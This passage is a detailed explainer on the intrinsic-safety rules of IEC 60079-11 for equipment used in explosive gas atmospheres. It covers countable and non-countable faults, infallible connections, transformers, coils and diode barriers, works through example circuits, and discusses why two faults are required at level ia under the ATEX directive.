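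The standard makes an exception to this otherwise pessimistic approach for some chips, including flash memory, that generate a higher voltage internally than they receive. The assessor can ignore that voltage if it never appears on an external pin in normal operation and the chip needs no external capacitors or inductors to generate it. If it does appear on a pin, the assessor applies it to that pin and to any pins with no internal connection, but not to the chip's other pins. Taken literally, the any-combination rule would let the higher voltage reach every pin. The exception probably spares many ordinary chips from that stricter treatment, but it makes the approach less consistent.

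Manufacturers cannot avoid these assumptions by showing that a failure is rare. The standard forbids analysis of integrated circuits based on the failure rates of particular failure modes, other than those it states. Its example is IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related control systems, which relies partly on estimates of how often dangerous failures occur. An analysis under IEC 61508 is not sufficient to demonstrate intrinsic safety. Even if a chip maker has excellent data showing that two pins will almost never short together, the assessor must still assume that they do.

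The ban appears in the 2023 edition as a clarification. According to the notes on the changes, many assessors already worked this way, and the aim was to make everyone do so.

### Programmable parts and software

The standard treats programmable components more strictly than any others. At ia and ib, their failure is always non-countable, however low their operating voltage or high their power rating. The category covers microprocessors, microcontrollers, programmable logic and memory chips, as well as larger chips that contain a processor or programmable logic among other functions.

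A microcontroller that switches off the output current when it gets too high therefore contributes nothing to an ia or ib assessment. The assessor assumes that it has failed, along with everything else that fails non-countably, and then applies the countable faults. An ia sensor may still contain a microcontroller, and its software may do anything, as long as resistors, diodes and other simple hardware keep the circuit safe without it. The IEC has since extended the category to some digitally adjustable resistors that read their setting from memory only at start-up.

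In one calculation, the assessor assumes at every level of protection that programmable components operate normally. This calculation finds the service temperature, which is the temperature a part experiences in use inside the equipment. Manufacturers may also use software to make and test the equipment.

At ic, software can do more. It may choose a safety setting, but hardware has to do the reacting whenever a spark is the danger. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives three examples:

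| Protective circuit | What a program may do | What a program may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Crowbar, which shorts the supply if the voltage gets too high | Set the voltage at which the hardware trips | Trip the crowbar |
| Voltage regulator that fixes the maximum output voltage | Set the target voltage | Form part of the loop that holds the voltage there |
| Current limiter that fixes the maximum output current | Set the target current | Form part of the loop that holds the current there |

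The rule is looser for heat. An ic program may be part of the control loop that keeps a surface cool enough or a component within its rating, for example by measuring a rising temperature and reducing the power.

The standard does not explain why it treats sparks and heat differently, but speed is a likely reason. A spark can ignite gas almost instantly, while a surface takes time to warm up, so a slow or briefly stalled program might still respond in time. The rules for resettable fuses fit this explanation. These plastic devices take a moment to act because their resistance rises sharply only when they get hot. According to another IEC interpretation sheet from May 2024, a designer may use them to limit heating, protect the ratings of other parts and set the maximum output power, but not to prevent sparks.

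## What makes a part infallible?

Electropedia's *infallible component* (2020) defines the term as a component or assembly "considered as not subject to certain specific fault modes", and leaves the conditions to IEC 60079-11. The assessor disregards those faults under this rule, which does not mean they are impossible, and the part can still fail in other ways. For example, an approved resistor is infallible against shorting but can still go open.

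The table gives the main cases at levels ia and ib.

| Part | Failure the assessor never applies | Failures the assessor may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Infallible connection | Breaking | Shorting to a neighbour that is too close |
| Approved transformer | Contact between the separated windings | A shorted output winding |
| Infallibly insulated coil | Falling resistance | Going open |
| Two blocking capacitors in series (ia) | Both shorting | Either one shorting or going open |
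| Two shunt diode paths in parallel (ia) | Both ceasing to limit the voltage | Faults in either path, but not both |

Each exemption removes a failure that the assessor would otherwise have to apply. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, if no countable fault can occur in a circuit, the assessor can skip the one-fault and two-fault cases. Using infallible parts does not guarantee this, because many can still fail in other ways that count, such as a resistor becoming an open circuit.

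### Connections that never break

Where a break would disconnect a protective part, such as a Zener diode, the simplest remedy is to provide spares.

A connector, such as a plug and socket, is infallible at ia if at least three independent contacts carry the connection in parallel, and at ib if at least two do. These numbers match the ordinary fault count, since two countable faults at ia can disconnect two of the three contacts and the third still works. If the plug can come out at an angle, there must be a contact at or near each end, presumably so that a tilted plug doesn't lose all of them at once.

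The surviving contacts must also be able to carry the whole current, which the 2023 edition made an explicit requirement. If an ia connection carries 0.3 A through pins rated at 0.2 A each, two pins must remain after two faults, so the connector needs four.

Two parallel wires, each able to carry the full current, form an infallible connection even at level ia, because the assessor may disconnect only one of them. The assessor must still consider what the loose end could touch.

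A single wire can also qualify as infallible. A solid conductor must be at least 0.5 mm in diameter and either have less than 50 mm of unsupported length or be fixed in place next to its connection point. A stranded wire or flexible ribbon can be slightly thinner, with a cross-section as small as 0.125 mm², but it must not flex in service and must be either under 50 mm long or secured.

On a circuit board, the designer can choose between one wide track and several narrower ones:

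| Parallel tracks | Minimum width of each at ia | Minimum width of each at ib |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| Two | 1 mm | Enough for the current |
| Three | Enough for the current | Not needed |

Where the table gives a width in millimetres, the copper must be at least 30 micrometres thick on the outside of the board and 24 micrometres on its inner layers. The same rules apply to vias, the metal-plated holes that join the layers, but use the hole's circumference instead of the track's width. A single 1 mm track is also acceptable at either level if a test or published data show that it can carry the maximum current.

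A 2 mm track of the minimum thickness has a cross-section of 0.06 mm², less than a third that of the thinnest acceptable solid wire. The two limits seem to be mainly about mechanical strength. The wire presumably needs more copper because it has to support itself, while the board supports the track along its whole length. The track thicknesses come from IPC-6012B, an electronics industry specification for circuit boards, with an allowance for tolerances.

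A soldered joint needs no spare to be infallible. It qualifies if the wire passes through a hole in the board and the solder is at or next to the hole. A surface-mounted part's joint qualifies if it follows the part maker's recommendations or a suitable industrial standard. IEC 60079-11 doesn't generally require anyone to verify compliance with the industrial standards it refers to, so ordinary good workmanship can be enough for a joint to count as infallible.

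All these connections also need an enclosure that keeps fingers out, even when the user has opened the equipment to reach the terminals. For a barrier's earth connection, the manufacturer can provide a secure terminal, two separate wires of at least 1.5 mm² each, or one wire of at least 4 mm².

### Transformers

A transformer passes power between two coils of wire through a magnetic field, so the coils need no electrical contact. In a mains-powered supply for an intrinsically safe circuit, one coil carries mains voltage and the other feeds the circuit that leads into the gas. A short between the coils could put mains voltage on that circuit.

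At levels ia and ib, the standard treats the separation between a transformer's windings as infallible if the manufacturer uses one of a few constructions. The windings can sit side by side or on different legs of the core, at the standard distances for their voltage. They can also lie one over the other, separated by solid insulation, which must be 1.0 mm thick for 250 V mains. The reduced distances for clean conditions do not apply to transformers.

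The remaining option is an earthed copper screen between the windings, and it works differently. The insulation between the mains winding and the screen may fail. If it does, current flows through the screen to earth until a fuse or circuit-breaker cuts off the supply. The screen only has to survive for that long, so its required thickness depends on the fuse:

| Fuse rating (A) | Minimum foil thickness (mm) | Minimum wire diameter for a wound screen (mm) |
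|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

A foil screen needs two mechanically separate leads, each able to carry the largest continuous current alone. A wire screen needs at least two electrically independent layers, each with its own connection. Every unearthed input line needs a fuse or circuit-breaker.

This arrangement relies on the fuse, and one fuse is enough, even at level ia. The assessor cautiously assumes that the fuse can carry 1.7 times its rated current indefinitely, but does not consider that a suitably rated fuse might fail to blow. On mains supplies of up to 250 V, its breaking capacity, the largest current it can safely interrupt, must normally be at least 1,500 A.

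The manufacturer's type test, done on samples of the design, uses the same assumption. For a mains-frequency transformer, the tester shorts one output winding, puts the full rated load on the others and raises the input current to between 1.70 and 1.87 times the fuse rating. The test lasts at least six hours, or at least twelve if the transformer has a thermal cut-out that resets itself. A cut-out that does not reset can end the test sooner.

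The windings must stay within the temperature limit of their insulation. After cooling, the insulation between them must withstand a high-voltage test. A screened transformer whose intrinsically safe winding need not be insulated from earth may exceed the temperature limit, provided it produces no flames.

Every transformer also gets a routine test before it leaves the factory. For one connected to 250 V mains, the tester applies 2,500 V between the mains winding and the secondary windings for at least a minute, or 3,000 V for at least a second. The insulation must not break down.

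For any transformer, approved or not, the standard also lets the assessor disregard a combination of internal faults that would raise the output voltage or current. Shorting some of the turns on the mains winding would in principle raise the output voltage, since the ratio of turns sets it. But shorted turns draw a heavy current and overheat, which may be why the standard excludes the case.

### Coils that keep their resistance

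The resistance of the long, thin copper wire in a relay coil or other inductor can limit the current. If neighbouring turns short together, current can bypass part of the wire and the resistance falls. At ia and ib, the assessor can rule this out only if the coil meets several conditions.

The coil must run at no more than two-thirds of its rated current, and its wire must be at least 0.05 mm in diameter. The wire also needs good insulation, such as a suitable grade of enamel or two layers of insulation. A thinner enamel is acceptable if it withstands the same voltage as the thicker grade and shows no more than six faults per 30 m of wire when tested.

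An infallibly insulated coil may therefore contain an average of one insulation fault every five metres. A pinhole in one turn does little harm if it faces sound enamel on the next, because two pinholes would have to line up to cause a short.

The manufacturer must then dry the finished coil and bind its turns together by dipping it, trickling resin into it or impregnating it under vacuum. The resin must fill the spaces between the wires as completely as possible. If it contains a solvent, the manufacturer must repeat the process, presumably because the solvent leaves gaps as it evaporates. Painting or spraying the outside does not count. The aim is probably to stop the turns from moving and wearing through their enamel.

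### Two capacitors in series

A capacitor blocks direct current but lets alternating current through, so a designer can use one to pass a signal between two circuits while keeping their steady voltages apart. The capacitor no longer provides this protection if it shorts.

One capacitor is enough if the distances inside and outside it meet the requirements for an infallible separation. These requirements are difficult to meet because a capacitor works by holding two conductors very close together.

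At ia, the designer can instead connect two ordinary capacitors in series. Both must have a solid dielectric, the insulating material between their conductors, and must run at no more than two-thirds of their rated voltage. The standard rules out electrolytic capacitors, including tantalum ones, which tend to leak a little direct current even when working properly. If the pair lies between an intrinsically safe circuit and one that is not, each capacitor must by itself withstand a test of at least 1,500 V.

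The standard counts only one of the two capacitors as failing if the total distance across the pair is enough for an infallible separation and the distance across each capacitor is at least half of that. Without this rule, two faults could short both capacitors. For an air gap at 30 V, the required distances are 2.0 mm in total and at least 1.0 mm across each capacitor.

This infallibility covers only direct current. The assessor must still account for the alternating current that the capacitors pass at the circuit's highest normal frequency. If the circuit on one side of the capacitors is an ordinary one, a sudden voltage of up to the peak of Um can also send a pulse through them, and the pulse must carry too little energy to ignite the gas.

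### Two diodes where the count suggests three

If a Zener diode in the barrier between the tank and the control room shorts, the output voltage collapses, which is safe, but it is dangerous if the diode fails as an open circuit.

If the barrier normally limits the output to 24 V and has a 160-ohm resistor after its diodes, a short across the field wires can draw 150 mA. If every diode has failed open and 250 V mains is on the ordinary terminals, the same short can draw about 1.6 A. The fuse will not have blown beforehand, because almost no current flows through it until someone shorts the wires, and the short may cause a spark before the fuse blows.

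Two diodes in parallel are enough at ib. At ia, two faults could remove both, but a third diode isn't needed because the standard accepts two parallel paths as infallible against failing to limit the voltage. Each path can be a single diode or a chain of them.

The paths must still meet several requirements:

- Each diode has to meet the two-thirds limit. If a 50 mA fuse protects a 24 V Zener diode, the diode may have to carry 85 mA continuously, which heats it with about 2 W, so it needs a rating of about 3 W.
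- Each diode must be able to carry the short-circuit current available at its position. This makes it less likely that a diode that fails short will then burn open.
- The path with the higher voltage sets the voltage of the whole assembly. If one path limits at 24 V and the other at 25 V, the assessor uses 25 V, because the lower path may be the one that has failed.
- In a barrier, resin or a permanently closed housing must prevent anyone from repairing or replacing the protective parts.

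The standard is stricter about voltage limiters that use a transistor or similar device, switched by a control circuit, instead of simple diodes. Two of these are enough only between intrinsically safe circuits, or where the manufacturer can show that no voltage surge can reach them. Associated apparatus exposed to surges needs three. Two simple diode paths are acceptable in either case.

#### What the routine tests buy

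If an ia barrier has only two diodes or diode chains instead of three, the manufacturer must test every diode individually by heating it to 150 °C for two hours and then subjecting it to pulses of current. The tester measures the voltage across the diode before and after.

The pulses simulate the current that flows when mains voltage reaches the barrier, before the fuse blows. If Um is 250 V, the fuse has a cold resistance of 10 ohms and nothing else is in series, the current could peak at about 35 A. The diode gets at least five such pulses, about 20 milliseconds apart. Each lasts as long as the fuse takes to open, or 50 microseconds if that is longer. The diode's voltage must not change by more than 5%.

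Testing can make up for a missing diode, presumably because the heat and pulses weed out diodes with hidden defects that might otherwise fail in service.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each diode has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having failed open, independently of the others. The chance that all of them have failed is 1 in 100 million with two diodes and 1 in a trillion with three. For two tested diodes to match three untested ones, the tests would have to cut each diode's chance of failure a hundredfold, to 1 in a million. Two hours in an oven and a few pulses seem unlikely to achieve that.

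But diodes in the same barrier are not independent. They may come from the same faulty batch, and the same surge hits all of them, so a third diode adds less protection than multiplying the failure probabilities suggests. The pulse test directly addresses the surge, which is probably the most likely event to destroy both diodes. Accepting the test in place of a third diode therefore looks sensible, though we would need data on real barriers to show that it gives equal protection.

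The requirement to test every diode is in the clause on diode safety barriers, which are by definition separate devices. The general clause on voltage-limiting shunts, which also covers two-diode assemblies built into larger equipment, doesn't mention the routine tests. It requires evidence that the type of diode can withstand the pulse, but a data sheet can provide that.

#### Interpretation Sheet 4

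The 2011 edition allowed the assessor to fail only one diode in an ia shunt, but a broken copper track would also disable the diode it led to, so the tracks had to be infallible as well. The list of changes in the 2023 edition describes an intention to relax this requirement by treating the whole path as the thing that fails, but the clause itself still refers only to the failure of "a single diode or Zener diode".

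In September 2025, the IEC clarified in Interpretation Sheet 4 that connections within the two paths do not need to be infallible. The assessor may apply countable faults to anything in one path, including its components, tracks, vias and separations, but must then apply none to the other path. The same applies to a pair of controlled voltage limiters.

Non-countable faults still apply to both paths. If the tracks to both diodes are too thin for the current, the assessor can break both, and the barrier loses its voltage limit before any countable fault has occurred. The ruling covers only connections within the paths, so a track that both diodes share still has to be infallible, because a single break in it would disconnect both.

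### Physics, statistics and convention

Manufacturers earn infallibility in four main ways, often in combination.

| Method | Example | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Material and distance | Insulation between transformer windings | Physics at high voltage, convention at low voltage |
| Redundancy | Three connector contacts, two shunt diodes | Convention, with a judgement about probability behind it |
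| Running parts below their ratings | Two-thirds limit on a shunt diode | Convention about a real physical effect |
| Testing | High-voltage test of every transformer | Statistics |

Whether a required separation distance reflects the breakdown of air depends on the voltage. Air does not normally break down below about 330 V, however narrow the gap, so a spark will not jump at 30 V. The 2.0 mm required at that voltage must therefore be there mainly to allow for dirt, moisture and stray solder, which fits with the much shorter distances allowed in cleaner conditions.

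The properties of air matter more at mains voltage. Air breaks down more easily at high altitude, where it is thinner. If associated apparatus may be used at air pressures between 60 and 80 kilopascals, the critical air gaps in and around its ordinary circuits must therefore be 1.34 times as wide. A pressure of 60 kilopascals corresponds to an altitude of about 4,200 m.

For evidence, the Bureau of Indian Standards text refers to IEC 60664-1, the general standard for insulation in low-voltage equipment. A note describes the main distances as similar to that standard's values for dirty surroundings and mains-level surges, and the reduced distances derive directly from the same standard. The distances are therefore much the same as those that protect people from electric shock and equipment from damage, and any experimental support comes from the wider study of low-voltage insulation.

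The redundancy rules are harder to derive from a principle. The fault count explains why an ia connector needs three contacts, but it would also require three wires, three capacitors and three diode paths, and the standard accepts two of each. There may be good reasons for each exception. For instance, connectors wear and get dirty, while a fixed wire is left alone. But a committee decided where to require three and where to accept two.

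Probability appears openly in one place, the test of how hot a battery gets. If the cells are properly separated, the tester shorts only one at a time. The reason, given in a note without a figure, is that more than one cell is extremely unlikely to short at the same moment. This is still compatible with the ban on using failure rates to assess integrated circuits, because the committee makes a rough judgement once, for everyone, and individual manufacturers cannot argue for their own.

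Infallibility requires more than running a part below its rating. A Zener diode that meets the two-thirds limit forms part of an infallible assembly only if there is a second path in parallel with it, and a resistor must also be of an approved type.

Testing gives the most direct evidence, though its strength varies. Every mains transformer gets its high-voltage test, and every diode in a two-diode ia barrier gets its heat and pulses. Coatings and resin need only a check for visible damage, and where there is confidence in the manufacturing process, the manufacturer can inspect a sample instead of every item:

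| Batch size | Items inspected, all of which must pass |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 8 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 32 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 80 |

If 5 items in a batch of 100 have cracked resin, a random sample of 8 will miss all of them about 65% of the time. In a batch of 10,000 with the same proportion cracked, a random sample of 80 will miss all the cracked items less than 2% of the time. In both cases, the assessor treats resin of sufficient thickness as infallible.

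Some parts qualify as infallible by meeting other standards. An optical isolator, which carries a signal across a gap as light, counts as an infallible separation if it meets the requirements for reinforced insulation in IEC 60747-5-5 at a sufficient voltage and its use meets a few conditions. The assessor does not have to verify the manufacturer's claim that the isolator complies with that standard. A thermal fuse that complies with IEC 60691 is assumed never to fail to open.

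## How does the fault count work out on an actual circuit?

The standard contains a worked example of a circuit with only two parts, a battery and a resistor. In the text printed by the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), the battery gives at most 23.5 V, the resistor is at least 300 ohms, and the gas is hydrogen (group IIC).

The worst spark comes from shorting the output, which draws 23.5 V / 300 Ω = 78.3 mA. With the safety factor of 1.5, that becomes 117.5 mA. The limit at 23.5 V is 275 mA, so the circuit passes easily.

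The resistor is of an approved type, so it can only fail open, which stops the current. A shorted battery cell lowers the voltage. None of the listed faults raises the current above 78.3 mA, so the maximum current is the same with zero, one or two faults, and a single resistor is enough for level ia.

That result depends on the resistor's power rating. With the output shorted, the resistor dissipates 23.5² / 300 = 1.84 W, so under the two-thirds rule it needs a rating of at least 2.76 W. A 3 W resistor meets this requirement, but the assessor could short a 2 W one as a non-countable fault.

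The resistor's two ends must also be far enough apart that the gap between them never fails. The conductors between the battery and the resistor need full spacing or resin too, because the resistor doesn't weaken a spark on the battery's side.

### Adding a coil or a capacitor

Another example in BIS connects the same battery and resistor to a coil of 100 millihenries and 1,100 ohms. The current is 23.5 V / 1,400 Ω = 16.8 mA, or 25.2 mA with the safety factor. For hydrogen, the curves for coils correspond to a stored energy of 40 microjoules over much of their range. This coil stores that much energy at 28.3 mA, so the circuit passes by only 3.1 mA.

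Unless the coil has infallible insulation, one countable fault can reduce its resistance and increase the energy it stores. The assessor may not assume a higher ratio of inductance to resistance than the coil's specification gives, so the inductance must fall at least in proportion to the resistance. The stored energy is greatest when the coil's remaining resistance equals the resistor's 300 ohms. The coil then has an inductance of 27 millihenries and carries 39.2 milliamps. With the safety factor applied, the energy is 47 microjoules, which is over the limit.

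At ia or ib, the designer would therefore need an infallibly insulated coil or a resistor of at least 353 ohms. This is pessimistic because shorting some turns of a real coil usually reduces its inductance faster than its resistance.

A circuit can also fail before the assessor applies any faults. In one of the standard's examples, a 30 V battery charges a 10-microfarad capacitor through a 10,000-ohm resistor in a methane mine. The safety factor raises the voltage to 45 V, where the curve permits only 3 microfarads.

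One remedy is to put a second resistor directly in series with the capacitor, which slows the capacitor's discharge into a spark. For a resistor of *R* ohms, where *R* is above 40, the standard lets the assessor divide the capacitance by 1 + *R*/28. With a 68-ohm resistor, the 10 microfarads count as 2.9, and the circuit passes.

### Three resistors with a diode across each

In the battery example, no countable fault increases the current. To illustrate the fault count with an invented circuit, suppose that a designer replaces the 300-ohm resistor with three 100-ohm resistors in series and connects a diode across each one, pointing against the normal current. The diodes could, for example, let a charging current flow back into the battery.

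In normal operation the diodes block current, so a short across the output still draws 78.3 mA. But a diode that fails as a short circuit bypasses its resistor. If the diodes meet the rating rules, each such failure is a countable fault.

| Diodes shorted | Resistance left (Ω) | Current (mA) | Safety factor | Current × factor (mA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 78.3 | 1.5 | 117.5 |
| One | 200 | 117.5 | 1.5 | 176 |
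| Two | 100 | 235 | 1.0 | 235 |

All three results are below 275 mA, so the circuit passes the spark assessment for ia. It passes only because a smaller safety factor applies after two faults; a factor of 1.5 would give 352.5 mA. A third short would leave no limiting resistance, but the assessor does not apply it because the assessment for ia includes at most two countable faults.

For this battery in hydrogen, at least about 128 ohms of resistance must remain after one fault and 86 ohms after two. The designer can use these figures to compare other ways of dividing the 300 ohms, again with a diode across each resistor.

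| Resistors (Ω) | Left after the worst single short (Ω) | Left after the worst two shorts (Ω) | Highest level for sparks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | No second diode | ic |
| 150 + 150 | 150 | 0 | ib |
| 100 + 100 + 100 | 200 | 100 | ia |
| 200 + 50 + 50 | 100 | 50 | ic |

The last circuit has as many resistors as the ia circuit and the same total resistance, but it doesn't even reach ib because a single 200-ohm resistor provides most of that resistance. When the assessor shorts the diode across this resistor as the first fault, the current with the safety factor is 352.5 mA.

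### Underrated diodes

The assessor has to check ratings in the faulty circuits as well as the fault-free one. When two diodes in the 100-ohm version short, the whole 23.5 V falls across the remaining resistor and its diode. The table shows the worst conditions for each part and the ratings it needs.

| Level | Worst power in a resistor (W) | Resistor rating needed (W) | Worst reverse voltage on a diode (V) | Diode rating needed (V) |
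|---|---|---|---|---|
| ib | 1.38 | 2.07 | 11.75 | 17.6 |
| ia | 5.52 | 8.28 | 23.5 | 35.3 |

The original circuit needed one 2.76 W resistor. At ia, the version with diodes needs three resistors of at least 8.28 W each, which is a good reason not to put diodes across current-limiting resistors.

Suppose the designer chooses diodes rated at 15 V. The rating rule allows two-thirds of that, or 10 V, across each diode. With no faults, the voltage across each diode is at most 7.8 V, but if one diode shorts, the voltage across each of the other two can reach 11.75 V. The diodes therefore don't meet the rule at ib, or at ia, where the voltage can go higher still.

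The three diodes' failures are now non-countable, so the assessor shorts all three at once. Only the battery's internal resistance then limits the current, and the circuit fails ia and ib with no countable faults applied. It can still pass at ic, where the assessor applies no countable faults and the diodes stay well within their full rating.

Diodes rated at 30 V are good enough for ib but give an odder result at ia. There, a diode exceeds its 20 V limit only after the other two have shorted, which uses up both countable faults. Read literally, though, the rule still makes all three diodes substandard at ia, so the assessor may short them all from the start. A circuit that would otherwise pass ia then fails because of a small shortfall in one rating that matters only in the rarest case.

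### A fused barrier with one, two or three diodes

The barrier between the tank and the control room is a more realistic example. The operating instructions in Leocom's *Zener barriers* show a commercial design with a fuse, three Zener diodes and a resistor. The short-circuit current is the Zener voltage divided by the resistance.

eximentor's *Method for Calculating the Pulse Load of Zener Diodes in Intrinsic Safety*, a blog post for equipment developers, works through a barrier that may receive 253 V mains. The barrier has a 50 mA fuse with a cold resistance of 11.34 ohms, and 19 V Zener diodes whose voltage may be up to 5% higher, at 19.95 V. Suppose a 100-ohm resistor follows the diodes.

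As long as one diode works, the output is at most 19.95 V and 199.5 mA. With the safety factor applied, the current is 299 mA, below the 464 mA limit for hydrogen at 20 V. If every diode fails open, the mains peak of 358 V can drive about 3.2 A into a short at the output before the fuse blows. This is far from safe, since the tables end at 45 V, where the limit is only 68 mA even with a safety factor of 1.0.

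The barrier's level therefore depends on whether the permitted faults can remove every diode.

| Diodes in parallel | After one opens | After two open | Level by plain counting | Level under the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No voltage limit | No second diode | ic | ic |
| Two | 19.95 V | No voltage limit | ib | ia, with the routine tests |
| Three | 19.95 V | 19.95 V | ia | ia |

Under the two-diode exception, the assessor may not open both diodes, which changes only one entry. The assessor still has a second countable fault to apply, but it does no harm, because opening the resistor or breaking the output wire stops the current. The worst-case output after two faults is therefore the same as after one, and it easily passes at a factor of 1.0.

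The exception also covers the track to each diode, as Interpretation Sheet 4 confirmed.

#### Checking the barrier's ratings

This assumes that the diodes have a sufficient power rating. By eximentor's calculation, the 85 mA that the fuse may pass indefinitely dissipates 1.70 W in a diode, so the diode needs a rating of at least 2.54 W. If the manufacturer fits 2 W diodes, their failures are non-countable and the barrier does not meet ia or ib, however many diodes it has.

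A supply of only about 21 V is enough to push 85 mA through the cold fuse and the diode.

The fuse lowers the power rating the resistor needs. A short at the output initially draws 199.5 mA, which would dissipate about 4 W in the resistor if it lasted. But the fuse limits the lasting current to 85 mA, which dissipates 0.72 W, so a rating of 1.08 W is enough. The standard assumes that a compliant resistor can withstand the brief surge.

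It makes no such assumption about the diodes. When mains voltage reaches the circuit, the current through the cold fuse can peak at 358 V / 11.34 Ω = 31.6 A. Using the fuse's published melting figure, eximentor calculates that the pulse lasts about 103 nanoseconds and puts 65 microjoules into the diode. According to its data sheet, the diode is rated for a surge of 5.3 A for 8.3 milliseconds, or about 878 millijoules, so it seems to have a very large margin.

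According to the post, the weakness of this method is that the published figure covers only the time until the fuse wire starts to melt, and current keeps flowing through an arc after that. If the assessor uses the fuse's opening time instead, the standard sets a minimum of 50 microseconds. The energy is then about 31 millijoules, still a twenty-eighth of the data-sheet figure.

Even this comparison overstates what the diode can withstand, because heat has less time to spread during a short pulse, and the peak current is six times the surge rating. eximentor recommends testing when in doubt and suggests adding a resistor in series with the fuse as further protection. A resistor of about 56 ohms would reduce the peak current to 5.3 A and drop only about 1.1 V in the signal loop at 20 mA.

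### Why the heating check is separate

A circuit that cannot make a dangerous spark may still get too hot. For the battery circuits, the spark and temperature results can differ widely.

Suppose the equipment sits in air at 40 °C and each watt heats a resistor by 20 °C. The single 300-ohm resistor dissipates 1.84 W and reaches 77 °C. In the version with three resistors and diodes, the last resistor dissipates 5.52 W after two faults and reaches 150 °C. That is too hot for temperature class T4, which allows at most 135 °C, even though the circuit passed the spark assessment for ia.

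The 8.28 W figure plays no part here, since it applies only when choosing the resistor's rating.

The faults also affect which devices the circuit may power. With the single resistor, a load can draw at most 23.5² / (4 × 300) = 0.46 W. In the other version, the maximum is 1.38 W after two diodes have shorted. The transducer described earlier has a nameplate input limit of 1.3 W, so at level ia it could run from the first circuit but not the second, even though the second circuit's voltage and current would both be acceptable.

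The barrier's output power matters in the same way, since it can heat the sensor at the tank.

### The assessor's procedure

For circuits simple enough to check against the published limits, BIS reduces the spark assessment to three steps: find the worst circuit, apply the safety factor and compare the result with the limits. An assessor can work through a design using the fuller procedure below, which also spells out the fault cases and the heating check.

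1. Establish the level of protection, gas group, temperature class and service temperature range, along with Um and any other limits on what may reach the terminals.

2. Draw the circuit with every value at the bad end of its tolerance. For the battery example, this means the highest voltage and the lowest resistance.

3. Sort the possible failures of every part, connection and gap into those that never apply, those that are countable and those that are non-countable. This sorting is provisional, because the ratings depend on faults elsewhere.

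4. Work out the worst circuit with no faults. Then apply whichever non-countable faults make it most dangerous.

5. For ia and ib, add each countable fault in turn, together with any failures it causes, and choose the worst non-countable faults again each time. For ia, do the same with each permitted pair.

6. Check the ratings again in all these circuits. If a part that seemed compliant exceeds its limit, reclassify its failures and return to step 4.

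7. In each circuit, find every place where a spark could meet the gas. At the output terminals, consider the worst load, including the capacitance and inductance that the nameplate will permit.

8. Apply the safety factor for that fault case and compare the result with the tables or curves. If the circuit is too complicated for them, use another method that the standard allows, such as the spark test apparatus.

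9. For equipment that will be in the hazardous area, make a separate search for the hottest surface, using a factor of 1.0. At ia and ib, choose the faults afresh, since the combination that produces the most heat may not produce the worst spark. At ic, apply no faults. Compare the temperature with the limit for the surface.

10. Put the resulting ratings on the nameplate or in the instructions, and list any conditions of use on the certificate. Specify the tests that the manufacturer must carry out on every unit, such as the heat and pulse tests for an ia barrier with two diodes.

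## Why are two faults considered enough?

Nobody seems to have derived the two-fault rule from data. European law requires equipment for the most dangerous places to survive two faults, but engineers were already following that rule before the law and left little record of how they chose it. It is sensible to demand more protection where gas is present more often, but that doesn't explain why the number should be two. People who later tried to attach probabilities to this argument had to make some large assumptions.

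### The rule in European law

Equipment for explosive atmospheres sold in the EU must comply with Directive 2014/34/EU, the ATEX equipment directive. Its consolidated text (European Union, 2026) sorts this equipment into categories. Category 1, which corresponds to zones 0 and 20, requires equipment either to have a second, independent means of protection that still works if the first fails, or to stay safe after "two faults occurring independently of each other". Level ia meets the second condition. The wording for category M1, which covers mines, is the same.

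The directive gives no number of faults for category 2, which corresponds to ib. Category 2 equipment has to stay safe despite frequent disturbances and the faults that a designer would normally take into account. Category 3 equipment only has to be safe in normal operation. The requirements for mining category M2 don't mention faults, only harsh conditions such as rough handling, because the operator is supposed to switch M2 equipment off when gas appears.

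The single fault for ib is therefore an interpretation. In *The EC 'SAFEC' Project*, Wilday, Wray and Brown (2003) read the directive's 1994 predecessor as requiring a fault tolerance of two for category 1, one for category 2 and zero for category 3. Fault tolerance is the number of faults that equipment can have and still do its safety job. British, German, French and Spanish safety institutes ran the EU-funded SAFEC project from 1999 to 2000 to work out how reliable the safety devices in such equipment need to be.

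The IEC defines its equipment protection levels in words, following the same pattern. Equipment at level Ga must not ignite gas in normal operation, during expected malfunctions or during rare ones. Level Gb omits the requirement for rare malfunctions, and Gc requires little beyond safety in normal operation. The definitions do not quantify "rare".

### More gas, more faults

To carry the same risk, equipment exposed to gas all year has to be far more reliable than equipment exposed for an hour a year. *Methods of protection in hazardous explosion risk*, a trade article, describes the basic philosophy as requiring at least two independent faults to coincide before an explosion. In zone 2, a gas leak could be regarded as one of those faults. In zone 0, the gas is already present without a fault, so all the protection has to come from the equipment.

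Wilday and colleagues put numbers on this. If *R* is the tolerable yearly risk of death, *d* the average number of deaths per explosion and *g* the share of the time that gas is present, then equipment may become an ignition source at most

*R* / (8,766 × *d* × *g*)

times per hour, where 8,766 is the number of hours in a year. They took *d* as 0.2, from records of explosions involving pressurized enclosures, and used the worst case for gas in each zone. The table shows the result for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year.

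| Zone | Share of time with gas | Tolerable dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.006 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 5.7 |

The shares of time are based on the hours of gas per year assumed for each zone, and those hours are disputed. Wilday and colleagues report that no standard includes them because some industries never accepted them. Experts who do use such figures disagree by a factor of ten. Lundteigen puts zone 2 at under 10 hours of gas a year, while a widely used American scale puts it at 10 to 100 hours and requires no protection below 10.

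Under simple assumptions, tolerating an extra fault does much more than make up for the extra gas. Suppose that each countable fault is present one time in a thousand, independently of the others, and that an ic circuit becomes dangerous with its first fault, an ib circuit with its second and an ia circuit with its third. By the SAFEC shares, an ib circuit in zone 1 is then dangerous in the presence of gas a tenth as often as an ic circuit in zone 2, and an ia circuit in zone 0 is dangerous a thousandth as often as the ic circuit. The equipment in the zone with the most gas is therefore by far the safest. An ia circuit in zone 0 would be dangerous as often as an ib circuit in zone 1 only if each fault were present 10% of the time, which would mean very unreliable parts.

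The matching argument supports having grades and putting the highest grade in zone 0. But if faults were independent, considering one fault would be enough nearly everywhere.

### Where the number came from

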